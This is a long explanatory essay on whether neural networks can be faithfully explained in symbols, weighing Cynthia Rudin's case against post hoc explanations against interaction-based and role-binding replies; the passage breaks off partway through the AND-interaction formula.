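# Can a neural network be faithfully explained in symbols? Rudin's argument and the interaction-based reply

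## What it means to explain a neural network

Explainable artificial intelligence is the part of machine learning research that studies how people can understand why a trained model gives its outputs. One dispute in the field is whether deep neural networks, the models behind current image recognisers and chatbots, can be explained faithfully. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that no explanation of an opaque model can match the model completely, and that decisions on matters like parole or medical care should be made using models people can follow directly. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University replies that a small sum of AND and OR relations between parts of an input closely reproduces a network's output on that input. The group supports this with proofs,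 most recently in Zhang, Ren and Lou's *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (2026). The two sides mean different things by "explanation" and "faithful", which accounts for a good part of their disagreement.

### What a network computes

A neural network is a function made up of many small numerical units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number in its input list x by a weight, adds the products and passes the total through a fixed function σ. Its output is y = σ(x · w), where w is the list of weights. The most common design, which Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2024) describe in their survey *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, arranges the neurons in layers. Each layer takes its inputs from earlier ones, and the last layer gives the prediction. A deep network has many layers. The network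 receives an image as the brightness of its pixels and a sentence as a vector (a list of numbers) for each word. It outputs a score for each possible label, or for each possible next word.

A training algorithm, not a person, sets the network's weights. It starts with random weights, compares the network's outputs with the correct answers on many examples, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

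Anyone who has the trained network can read every weight and repeat every multiplication, but Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that this does little to help people understand it. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, yet after training it has millions of weights, and researchers still cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog. One reason is that people can keep only a handful of items in mind at once. The other is that most networks spread information over many numbers, so that a single number, as Ciatto and colleagues put it, is nearly meaningless apart from its neighbours. A weight of 0.37 between two neurons, for example, does not stand for "ear" or "whisker".

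A full printout of the arithmetic correctly describes how the network produced its output, but it is useless to someone who wants to know why the label was "cat". A useful answer has to be much shorter and use terms the person already knows. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) treat explanation as a kind of compression for this reason. They add that shortness is not enough, because a zip file is shorter than the data it holds but doesn't help anyone understand that data.

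### Post hoc explanations and interpretable models

Rudin uses "black box" to mean a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or kept secret by its owner. Deep networks tend to be the first kind. A secret scoring formula might be simple and still be a black box to the defendant whose bail depends on it. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) add in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that opacity depends on who is looking, because a model that its developers understand may still be opaque to a doctor or a patient.

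There are two ways to get an explanation. One is to keep the black box and explain it afterwards, which is called a post hoc explanation. In Rudin's usage, this is a separate model that replicates most of the black box's behaviour, such as a short list of rules fitted to its outputs. Researchers often call this separate model a surrogate. The other way is to make the predictions with an interpretable model, one whose designers have restricted its form so that people can follow its computation. Many readers would count a list of three if-then rules about age and past offences as interpretable. An interpretable model needs no separate explanation that could disagree with it. Rudin does not offer a single definition of interpretability, which she thinks varies by field. She describes a spectrum from fully transparent models to lightly restricted ones, such as a model whose output must rise whenever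 a certain input rises.

*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes these as two rival schools that disagree mainly about how to ensure that explanations are faithful to the model. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), which Rudin co-authored, favours interpretable models where they are feasible. But it acknowledges that nobody knows how to build a large language model that way, and that post hoc methods are often the only tools available for explaining one.

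Neurosymbolic systems are a mixed design. They use a network to turn raw input into symbols, then reason over the symbols by explicit rules. A person can trace the reasoning from symbols to answer, and that trace is accurate for the rule-based half. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) notes, however, that the trace does not explain how the network arrived at its symbols.

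Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A local explanation accounts for one prediction, for example that a loan application failed because the applicant's debts exceed half their income. A global explanation accounts for the whole model, on every application it might receive. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) notes that a local surrogate aims to match the model only near one input, while a global one may smooth over regions where the model behaves quite differently. The Shanghai group's explanations are local. Zhang, Ren and Lou build a new sum for each input, so even a perfect explanation of one prediction does not explain the next.

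### Fidelity and faithfulness

Rudin uses an example to show that an explanation can approximate a model's outputs without using the same inputs. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data she has worked with, so a rule that predicts from race alone could reproduce such a model's outputs fairly well.

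Suppose a model predicts rearrest for everyone with three or more past convictions and for nobody else. Among 100 people, 45 of the 50 in group A have that many convictions, as do 5 of the 50 in group B. The rule "predict rearrest for everyone in group A and nobody else" agrees with the model on 90 of the 100 people, even though group membership is not one of the model's inputs. If a person's group changed from A to B but their record stayed the same, the rule's prediction would change and the model's would not.

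*Fidelity* is how closely an explanation reproduces a model's outputs on a stated set of inputs, and the rule's fidelity here is 90%. *Faithfulness* is how well an explanation describes the way the model computes its outputs, and the rule's description of that computation is wrong.

The words "on a stated set of inputs" matter. In a different hundred people, where 25 in each group have three or more convictions, the same rule agrees with the same model only half the time. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, writes this dependence into the definition. If f is the model, g the surrogate and μ the distribution from which the test inputs come, the disagreement between the two is

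D = E[(g(X) − f(X))²], with X drawn from μ,

and a different μ can give a different verdict. Burger trained a small network to separate two classes of points in a plane, picked 50 places where the network was almost undecided, and fitted a simple logistic model around each. Averaged over the whole neighbourhood, the squared disagreement was 0.054. Close to the point under explanation it was 0.109, about twice as large. The surrogates were least reliable in the very spot they were there to explain, and a single overall score would have hidden it.

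Fidelity also does not directly measure accuracy about the world. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and then trained a linear model to imitate the network. The imitation accounted for 92% of the variation in the network's outputs but only 67% of the variation in actual costs. The network accounted for 87% of the variation in costs, and an ordinary linear model fitted directly to the data accounted for 78%. The 8% that the imitation missed evidently included whatever made the network better than a simple model. Like many researchers, Eshbaugh uses "faithful" for agreement with a network's outputs, which this report calls fidelity.

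Part of the confusion arises because researchers have never agreed on what faithfulness means. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece about language-processing models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. A judge who reads a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a risk score may be worse off than one who reads none. Jacovi and Goldberg found no shared definition behind the tests researchers use for faithfulness, only three assumptions that the tests rely on and researchers seldom state.

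- The *model assumption* holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This is what licenses fidelity as a test of faithfulness. A mismatch in outputs does show that something is wrong with an explanation, but a match proves less, since two sorting programs can return the same list every time and get there by different steps.
- The *prediction assumption* holds that on similar inputs a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation that changes sharply between two nearly identical inputs with the same output therefore counts as unfaithful. The assumption is more use for catching bad explanations than for certifying good ones, which could mean checking the entire input space.
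- The *linearity assumption* holds that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. It stands behind heat maps, which colour the important words or pixels, and behind the test of deleting those words to see whether the prediction changes. The Shanghai group drops the independence, because its method gives effects to sets of parts acting together.

Jacovi and Goldberg agree with Rudin that an explanation loses information and so must be wrong somewhere, and they call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn". Unlike Rudin, they conclude that researchers should measure degrees of faithfulness, for a particular model and task or for a particular region of inputs, so that they can say when an explanation is good enough to use. They also want researchers to test every claim of inherent interpretability in the same way as a post hoc explanation. Researchers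 had treated attention (the part of a language model that weights some words more heavily than others) as inherently interpretable until later experiments cast doubt on that.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a stricter and more exact definition. They use "behavioural faithfulness" for agreement in outputs, or fidelity. Explanatory faithfulness requires the explanation to work in steps, with values at each step close to those in the corresponding layer of the network. Zhang, Ren and Lou instead divide the faithfulness of their sums into fidelity (the sum matches the network on every partly hidden version of the input) and conciseness (the sum has few terms). Neither refers to what happens in the layers between input and output. In *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, the same group (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) concedes that matching outputs cannot fully guarantee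 that two models use the same patterns of inference, and looks for further support in whether the same relations turn up across inputs.

This vagueness is common. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to review 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation was meant to achieve. Afroogh and colleagues do give definitions, but under them a model no longer counts as a black box if a second model is completely faithful to it. This makes a completely faithful explanation of a black box impossible by definition, whatever experiments show.

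### Three uses of "symbolic"

The word "symbolic" is also ambiguous. Its most familiar use is for a readable rule, such as "if past convictions ≥ 3, predict rearrest". Ciatto and colleagues call a language symbolic when both people and computers can interpret it, and they adopt three requirements. The language must have a set of symbols, a grammar for combining them in possibly unlimited ways, and a meaning for every symbol and every permitted combination. Numbers are technically symbols, but the arrays of numbers inside a network usually don't meet these requirements. Their size is fixed in advance, which rules out open-ended combination, and their single entries seldom mean anything alone. Their survey covers 132 methods for extracting symbolic knowledge from models that use such arrays. The extracted rule is readable, but it is commonly a surrogate, so it can misdescribe the network even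 when a person understands the rule fully.

When cognitive scientists call a neural network "symbolic", they mean that it internally holds discrete constituents arranged by something like syntax. A network that stored a sentence by adding up one vector per word would store "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" identically. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose that networks avoid this by binding each word (a filler) to its position (a role), so that in the first sentence "cats" is stored as the subject and "dogs" as the object. In their formula the stored vector is W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b, where fᵢ and rᵢ are the vectors for a filler and its role, ⊗ multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other, and W and b rescale and shift the result.

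To test the idea, they fitted vectors of this form to a network's own internal vectors, substituted the fitted ones and checked whether the network still behaved as before. It largely did, and they found such structure in all seven large language models they examined. They could also edit the structure. When they moved "clever" from the subject's adjective to the object's in the stored form of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if the sentence had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". This goes well beyond matching outputs, because a change inside the network had the predicted effect. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that fluent, human-like behaviour no longer counts in favour of symbols in the mind, now that networks without built-in symbols produce it. It says the case for symbols needs new evidence, or a better account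 of how networks might implement symbolic systems, and the editing result is the sort of evidence it describes.

The Shanghai group uses "symbolic" to mean an interaction, which is a set of input parts with a number attached. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a physics prompt in which the words "laws", "of" and "motion" form an interaction. When all three are present, they together add 0.41 to the model's score for "acceleration" as the next word. This is an AND interaction, because hiding any one of the words removes the 0.41. An OR interaction takes effect when at least one of its parts is present.

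Like a rule, an interaction is discrete and a person can read it. It lacks the kind of syntax McCoy and colleagues look for, because the set specifies which words must be present but not their roles. Word order affects the number only through the particular sentence from which it was calculated. An interaction also has no specific location in the network. Zhang, Ren and Lou contrast their work with research on individual neurons and circuits and attribute each interaction to the network as a whole, so the 0.41 can be correct even if no neuron responds to "laws of motion".

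## Rudin's argument and the stronger claim that no symbolic explanation exists

Rudin released her paper as a preprint in 2018 and published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019. The survey *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the field as still organised around her distinction between models people can read and black boxes explained afterwards. Her case against post hoc explanation rests on a short passage that begins "Explanations must be wrong." The steps of the argument are as follows.

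1. An explanation is a separate model, simple enough for people to follow, that replicates most of a black box's behaviour.
2. An explanation that was completely faithful to the black box would equal it, and nobody would need the black box any more.
3. Any explanation of a black box that people still need is therefore wrong for some inputs.
4. People who cannot tell whether an explanation is correct can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.
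5. For high-stakes decisions they should use an interpretable model instead.

Rudin's recommendation to switch to interpretable models also depends on their accuracy. She holds that they usually predict about as well as complicated models on structured data (tables of meaningful quantities such as age or income).

### What the replacement argument proves

Let f be the black box and g an explanation that people can follow. If g(x) = f(x) for every input x, people could use g and discard f. So if no model that people can follow does exactly what f does, every such g differs from f on at least one input. This reasoning is valid, but its conclusion is weak because it doesn't limit how often g differs from f. It applies equally to an explanation that differs from f on one loan application in a million and to one that differs on half of them.

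Rudin's argument also conflates fidelity with faithfulness. Suppose a network with thousands of weights predicted rearrest for exactly those people with three or more past convictions. A one-line rule would then have perfect fidelity and could replace the network. Rudin says the original model would be interpretable in such a case. It would be more accurate to call it replaceable, because its arithmetic would be no easier to follow and the rule may not describe that arithmetic.

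The replacement step in Rudin's argument doesn't apply to local explanations. A bank might tell an applicant that its model refused the loan because their debts exceeded half their income, and that it would refuse any otherwise identical application with debts above that level. This explanation could be exactly right for those applications, and the bank would still need the model for all the others. Rudin needs a different argument against local explanations, which is that people often don't know which cases they hold for.

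Her definition also leaves out some kinds of explanation, though she presents it only as the most common use of the word. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat a network's internal workings as an existing explanation that researchers should recover. A correct account of one part of those workings would be incomplete but not wrong, and it would not replace the network. Rudin's argument fits surrogates best, and critics still use it against them. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) objects that a separate mechanism produces these explanations after the fact, with no formal connection to the original model. The Shanghai group tries to supply such a connection with its theorems.

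### Ninety per cent agreement

Rudin gives the example of an explanation model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time. She argues that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, people cannot trust the explanations or the black box.

The 10% refers to predictions, which a court with both models can easily check by running them on the same defendant and seeing whether they agree. Out of 1,000 defendants, the court could set aside the 100 or so explanations that predict the wrong output, but this check would not show whether the other 900 give the right reason.

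An explanation can match a model's predictions in most cases and still give the wrong reason in every case. The earlier rule that predicted rearrest from group membership agreed with its model on 90 people out of 100, but its stated reason was wrong for all 100. Rudin considers this a more important problem than imperfect agreement.

Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, put the point about agreement more cautiously. They write that people cannot trust an explanation that differs from the black box "often enough", but they don't say how often that is. Rudin also avoids "must" in her other statements. Her lecture slides, hosted by Duke University, describe "most" explanations as flawed or incomplete, and she says in SPIE's interview *Beyond the black box* that they are "generally" unfaithful or too incomplete to be useful. Experiments can test these claims about how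 existing methods perform, but the replacement argument alone could not establish them.

### Race and the COMPAS score

Rudin's main real example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in parole and bail decisions to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica collected the COMPAS scores, ages, criminal histories, gender and race of thousands of people, and fitted a linear model, which adds up a fixed number of points for each characteristic, to imitate the scores. The number for race was significantly different from zero even with age and criminal history in the model, so ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

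Rudin and Carlson reply that COMPAS seems to depend nonlinearly on age, so that a year of age changes the score more at some ages than at others. They report that they found no evidence for ProPublica's claim when they used machine learning methods and allowed for this nonlinearity.

Fitting a straight line to a curved relationship can make the effect of one variable look like an effect of another. Suppose a score depends only on age and is 10 at age 20, 4 at age 30 and 2 at age 40. Group A consists of one person aged 20 and one aged 40, and group B of two people aged 30. Both groups have an average age of 30, but the average score is 6 in group A and 4 in group B. The best-fitting linear model of age and group subtracts 0.4 points per year of age and adds 2 points for being in group A, even though group has no effect on the score.

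The COMPAS formula is secret, and Rudin writes only that it may well not depend on race beyond race's correlation with age and criminal history. She objects to using the linear model to infer what goes into the score. She proposes calling such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends", since they describe how predictions vary with people's characteristics. An automated message telling a defendant that COMPAS predicts arrest "because you are black" would be false if COMPAS never used race, however well the linear model matched its scores.

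The example is a strong objection to surrogates fitted to a collection of outputs, but a weaker one to methods that can query the model directly. Researchers with access to a network can change one input, hold the others fixed and see whether the output changes, which ProPublica could not do with a secret score. This test would settle whether the network responds to that input, but would not show how the network gets from the input to the output.

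### The husky and the flute

Rudin's other example is saliency maps, which are heat maps of an image. She shows a photograph of a Siberian husky with two of these maps. One marks the evidence for the label "Siberian husky" and the other marks the evidence for "transverse flute", but they look almost the same. Someone who saw only the first might think it explained why the network recognised a dog.

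The maps resemble each other because they tend to highlight edges, whatever the label. Rudin complains that researchers often hide this by showing only the map for the correct label. The maps for several labels could be identical even if the network were always wrong, so a sensible-looking map is not evidence that either the map or the network is good.

The objection is that the maps leave out information, and it would hold even if both were accurate. A map can correctly show which pixels the network uses without showing what the network does with them. An explanation that listed which parts count for "husky", which count against it and by how much would partly answer the objection. The problem remains for saliency maps themselves. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that maps based on gradients (how fast the output changes as each pixel changes) fail basic sanity checks.

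Rudin and Carlson acknowledge that the maps are sometimes useful, as when one shows that a network misclassified an object because it was responding to a completely different part of the image. They warn against using a black box with such explanations in place of an interpretable model, but they do not claim that explanations of black boxes are always useless.

### Trusting a model without an explanation

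Rudin's step from distrusting an explanation to distrusting the black box assumes that people have no better reason to trust the black box. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, reject that assumption for medicine. They share much of Rudin's diagnosis, and describe failures of current explanation techniques that could mislead a doctor deciding about an individual patient. But they recommend testing models rigorously on data from inside and outside the institution that developed them, and they caution against requiring explainability for models in clinical use.

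On this view, a hospital may rely on a black box that has performed well in trials, which Rudin argues against. The disagreement is about what testing can catch. Average accuracy on past patients is of limited help in answering two questions on Rudin's slides: whether the model will be right about the current patient, and whether a typing error produced this prediction.

COMPAS takes more than 130 entries, so typing errors are a serious problem. If clerks mistype 1% of entries independently, the chance that a form with 130 entries contains at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. Rudin estimates that more than half of forms contain a mistake, and notes that such mistakes sometimes decide whether a person gets bail. If the score came from a short rule that uses age and past offences, the defendant could find the mistake. COMPAS also doesn't account for how serious the current crime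 is. A validation study would not reveal this omission, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know about it.

Tests can miss faults in the data as well. Rudin and Carlson cite X-ray networks that relied on text in the image identifying the type of equipment instead of on the patient's anatomy. Such a network can score well wherever the type of equipment correlates with the disease. Testing at other hospitals, which Ghassemi and colleagues recommend, might expose the fault because the equipment there differs, but somebody would still have to find out why the network fails.

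### Explanations as idealisations

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) accepts that explanations are wrong somewhere but denies that this matters as much as Rudin thinks. Fleisher reconstructs the complaint of Rudin and others as a "rationalization objection" with three premises. The first two are that explanation models compute a different function from the black box and that they reproduce it imperfectly. The third is that a model with both faults probably does not give people a significant degree of understanding. Fleisher accepts the first two premises and rejects the third.

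The reason comes from the philosophy of science. Scientists often use idealisations, which are deliberate misrepresentations in a model. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure and volume to its quantity and temperature by treating the molecules as if they did not interact. Real molecules do interact, but a student who learns the law still learns something about gases. A model of food sharing among vampire bats assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Both assumptions are false, but they help biologists isolate how returning favours can be beneficial in the long run.

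Fleisher argues that LIME, a widely used method, works in the same way. To explain one decision, LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for example by greying out parts of a picture or changing the income on a loan application. It runs the black box on each copy and fits a linear model to the results, giving the most weight to copies that resemble the original. The user then sees which features most influenced the linear model's output.

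The linear model is false as a description of a deep network, but Fleisher sees three benefits in it as an idealisation. It is simple enough to follow. It sets the influence of some features to zero, which flags them as making no important difference. It also concentrates on small changes near the applicant's own case, which are the changes the applicant can act on. In one experiment, LIME revealed that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The explanation exposed this flaw without copying the classifier exactly. Rudin and Carlson make a similar concession about misplaced attention.

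Rudin could reply in several ways, some of which Sullivan (2024) supplies in *SIDEs*, while agreeing with Fleisher that falsehood as such is not the problem. Physicists know when they can ignore interactions between molecules, because they can add correction terms to the gas law and show that these become negligible at low pressure and high temperature. The Dutch health institute RIVM, by contrast, once used a bad idealisation. It modelled nitrogen pollution from roads as if it spread only 5 kilometres, while pollution from farms could travel much further. This saved computing time but shifted the blame from highways to farms. A user of LIME needs to know whether its explanation is like the gas law or like RIVM's model.

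Sullivan suggests tests for this. One is whether the explanation gives the same output as the black box on every input. In experiments Sullivan cites, the best of the tested methods reached only about 85% agreement, worse than the 90% in Rudin's hypothetical case, and LIME often did worse still. Another test is whether the decision stays the same when the features that are irrelevant according to the explanation are removed. If debt and income were supposedly all that mattered, deleting the applicant's postcode should change nothing. Sullivan knew of no experiment that properly captured this second test, but had indirect evidence that LIME would do badly on it, because researchers had built classifiers for which LIME and SHAP, a similar method that uses game theory to divide a prediction among the inputs, hid the most important feature. The Shanghai group's masking procedure also removes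 inputs and compares outputs, so it is more relevant to Sullivan's second test than a surrogate fitted to a whole population would be.

People who use the gas law usually know enough physics to recognise what is false in it, but a loan applicant who reads a list of important features lacks the background to do the same and may take the list literally.

Fleisher's own account of what institutions owe people also supports Rudin's argument. Fleisher writes that if a bank tells an applicant that low income led to the refusal, low income must have driven the decision, or the bank has failed to respect the applicant's right to an explanation. An idealisation might help an engineer find a fault and still fail to meet that standard.

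Finally, biologists cannot replace the bats they study with a simpler species, so an idealised model may be the best they can get, whereas a court can often choose a simpler risk score. Fleisher's defence is therefore strongest where a black box predicts substantially better than any model people can follow, and Fleisher says post hoc methods are meant for those cases. Fleisher also admits that existing methods often disagree about which features mattered, and that successful uses may be rare so far. The defence shows only that post hoc explanation is not ruled out in principle.

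### The price of an interpretable model

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that people should test, rather than assume, the claim that interpretable models are as accurate as black boxes. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) offers one such test, using AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A black box reached an AUC of 0.917. A generalised additive model, which stays readable because it adds up a separate curve for each input, reached 0.900, and a predictor built from the black box's SHAP explanations reached 0.895.

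The black box had a small advantage here. Its explanations also conveyed nearly as much about the task as the interpretable model did, and the study concludes that an accurate black box with explanations performs well. But these figures measure how well each predictor does the task, not whether the explanations describe the black box's computation, which was the subject of Rudin's complaint about COMPAS.

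The study also proves a guarantee for a related method, partial dependence, which plots how a model's average output changes as one input varies. If the inputs are statistically independent, these curves form the best possible additive summary of the model. If the inputs are dependent, researchers can measure how far the summary departs from the model. At least for this method, that answers Rudin's worry that nobody can know how reliable an explanation is. But the guarantee does not apply to her recidivism data, because age and criminal history are correlated with race.

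In 2026, Rudin made her objection to black boxes conditional on accuracy. In an April keynote, reported in INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), she argued that where outcomes are uncertain, nobody is justified in defaulting to a black box when an interpretable model performs just as well. In an August interview with AIhub, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), she accepted black boxes where mistakes matter little or where a person can check the result. Her example was software that outlines organs in medical images, because a person can correct the outlines afterwards.

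Rudin's keynote also included a case in which her team learned something true about a black box. A widely used model predicted breast cancer risk from mammograms years in advance, without showing why. The team discovered that it relied heavily on differences between the left and right breasts. They then built a much simpler model that compares the two breasts explicitly and performs nearly as well. Rudin thinks such a discovery should be used to replace the black box, but the case is still hard to reconcile with the idea that nothing reliable can be learned about how a black box works.

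### The claim attributed to Rudin

The Shanghai group has at times attributed to Rudin a stronger position than the one in her paper. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) aims to prove that trained networks encode a small number of symbolic interactions. The introduction to its first version, from May 2023, said Rudin believed that many features in a network could not be explained as symbolic concepts. The later version's introduction drops this claim, treats the question as open, and names nobody who thinks the answer is no. In their 2024 paper on how networks learn interactions, Ren and colleagues describe her view more accurately, as a warning that inaccurate post hoc explanations would be harmful in high-stakes applications.

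Rudin argues that a separate model that imitates a black box is inaccurate somewhere. The stronger claim, that the features inside the network have no symbolic description, does not follow. Even if someone proved that such a description exists, that would not settle whether a court should rely on it.

Rudin's other work also counts against attributing the stronger claim to her. She and Carlson argue that researchers can generally find an accurate and interpretable model, even among neural networks. They describe a network that identifies a bird by comparing its head, throat and other parts with typical bird parts from the training images, and that shows the user each comparison. Rudin told AIhub that researchers currently have no idea how to make large language models interpretable, because nobody knows what interpretability means for them. She called this an important direction for future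 work, which suggests that she regards the problem as unsolved rather than impossible.

The claim that no symbolic explanation exists is false if taken literally. A network with 20 yes-or-no inputs has only 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible input combinations. A table listing the network's output for each combination would describe it in symbols with perfect fidelity, but no one could learn much by reading it. Anyone who defends the claim must therefore mean that a faithful description would be too long to follow, or that its symbols would mean nothing to people.

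### An argument for impossibility

The computer scientist Walid Saba does defend impossibility, on grounds of meaning, in an article for Communications of the ACM. Saba responds to two researchers, Browne and Swift, who had argued that there can be no explanation without semantics, that is, without meanings for the things the explanation mentions. They saw two options. Researchers could find the meanings presumed to exist inside a network, or they could concede defeat. Saba recommends conceding defeat, with this argument:

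- There can be no explanation without semantics.
- There can be no semantics unless people can recover the parts from which a whole was composed.
- Neural networks compose their parts irreversibly.
- So nobody can explain a deep neural network.

The middle two premises come from a 1988 paper by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. They observed that people who can think "dogs chase cats" can also think "cats chase dogs", because both thoughts are built from the same parts. Symbolic systems have this property by design. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the neural networks of the time lacked it and were therefore poor models of the human mind. Saba adapts their argument about human thought to explanations of machines.

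Saba starts with the kind of explanation Browne and Swift had in mind. A network labels an image "building" because a neuron that usually responds to hubcaps has an activation of 0.32, and it would have labelled the image "car" if the activation had been 0.87. Suppose this neuron has just two inputs, x₁ and x₂, with weights w₁ and w₂, and outputs x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ whenever the total is positive. Infinitely many combinations of inputs and weights give 0.87, so nobody can tell from the activation alone which one produced it. For example, 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.37 and 0.3 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.3 both equal 0.87.

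That is true, but someone explaining a network has more than the 0.87 to work with. Training has fixed the weights, and a computer can record both inputs as the network runs. Ordinary arithmetic is irreversible in the same sense, since a total of 7 could come from 3 + 4 or 2 + 5, and people explain the total by looking at the sum that produced it. Saba says that symbolic systems keep a record of how their parts were assembled. A network's wiring diagram and recorded activations are also such a record, but their entries have no obvious meaning. The argument therefore depends on whether researchers can find meanings for them, and irreversibility adds little to it.

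Saba acknowledges that groups of neurons can jointly represent a feature such as a cat's whiskers, and researchers have found more abstract examples. McCoy and colleagues cite an analysis that found a component of a language model's internal vectors that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers amplified this component, the model kept mentioning the bridge. It is harder to tell whether a network keeps such features separable when it combines several of them.

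### Recovering the parts from a vector

McCoy and colleagues' account of how networks bind words to grammatical roles is directly relevant here. In their formalism, a simple calculation called unbinding recovers which item fills which role. The recovery is exact when the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

For example, suppose the letters A, B and C have the values 1, 2 and 3, the vector for first position is (1, 1), and the vector for second position is (1, −1). The pair CA is stored as 3 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1) = (4, 2), and AC as (4, −2). Half the sum of the entries in (4, 2) is 3, which gives the first letter, C, and half their difference is 1, which gives the second, A, although neither entry stands for a letter by itself.

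If the vector for second position had been (2, 2), a multiple of the first, CA and AB would both have become (5, 5), and nobody could tell them apart. Whether composition is reversible therefore depends on which vectors a network has learned, not merely on its use of vectors.

McCoy and colleagues tested whether real networks learn suitable vectors. In one experiment, they trained ten copies of a network to reverse lists of letters, so that Q M Z became Z M Q. Each copy had to encode the whole list in a single vector before producing the answer, and each reversed every list in a test set it had not seen in training. They then ran their substitution test on that vector. They also tested large language models, studying GPT-OSS in most detail, on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language.

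Their test on new combinations of word and role counts most against Saba. They fitted the method to sentences that included "scientist" but never as the subject, and it still worked on sentences where "scientist" was the subject. It would have failed if the networks had memorised a separate code for each pairing of word and role. The networks evidently combine words and roles systematically, which is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn had said was missing.

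Evidence from behaviour mostly supports the same conclusion. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* describes a long debate over Fodor and Pylyshyn's criticism, although Saba writes that it has never been answered. Some critics replied that specialised networks could be more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn had claimed, and others that people were less systematic than they had claimed. According to more recent evidence, about 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an early language model, had a grammatical structure not found in any sentence of its training data. The same review reports that trivial changes in capitalisation or spelling could still alter a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. It concludes in 2025 that a gap between networks and people remained but was smaller than ever.

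McCoy and colleagues claim that networks have implicit symbolic structure "at least in many cases", and they looked mainly at tasks that researchers have long described in symbols. Their result is enough to refute the claim that such structure is impossible, but it doesn't show how much of what a network does on other tasks can be described in a similar way. Their fitted vectors are approximations of the network's own, made after training. Rudin could accept the result and still object that the approximation sometimes behaves differently from the original.

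## How an output is split into AND and OR interactions

Rudin objects that a surrogate disagrees with its network somewhere. The Shanghai group avoids this problem by considering only versions of one input, such as a sentence, with different parts hidden. On that set of inputs, a sum of interaction effects can match the network's output exactly.

### Running the network on every masked version

The researcher first chooses n parts of the input. In a sentence these are usually words or phrases, and in an image they are patches. In their 2026 study of how symbolic patterns emerge, Zhang and colleagues use about ten parts and leave the rest of the input visible throughout.

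A network gives many outputs at once, so the researcher also picks a single number v to explain. The usual choice is the log odds of one label or next word, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network assigns to it. The log odds are 0 when p is 0.5, about 2.2 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.99.

Whether the output is measured as log odds or as a probability affects which interactions appear. Suppose the log odds are 0 with two words hidden, 2 with either word visible and 4 with both visible. Each word adds 2 whether or not the other is visible, so the words do not interact. The corresponding probabilities are 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98. Either word alone adds 0.38, but both together add only 0.48 instead of 0.76. An explanation of the probability would therefore contain an interaction of −0.28 that an explanation of the log odds lacks.

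Next, the researcher runs the network on every masked version of the input, replacing the hidden parts with a neutral baseline value. Each part is either visible or hidden, so an input with n parts has 2ⁿ versions. Ten parts need 1,024 runs, and each additional part doubles the number. In their study of fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues report that calculating all the interactions for one input took 30 to 50 seconds on average. For longer inputs, they refer to approximate algorithms that reduce the computation by assuming that only a few effects are large.

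### The effect of an AND interaction

Let v(S) be the output when only the parts in S are visible, and let |S| be the number of parts in S. The effect of the AND interaction among those parts is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T),

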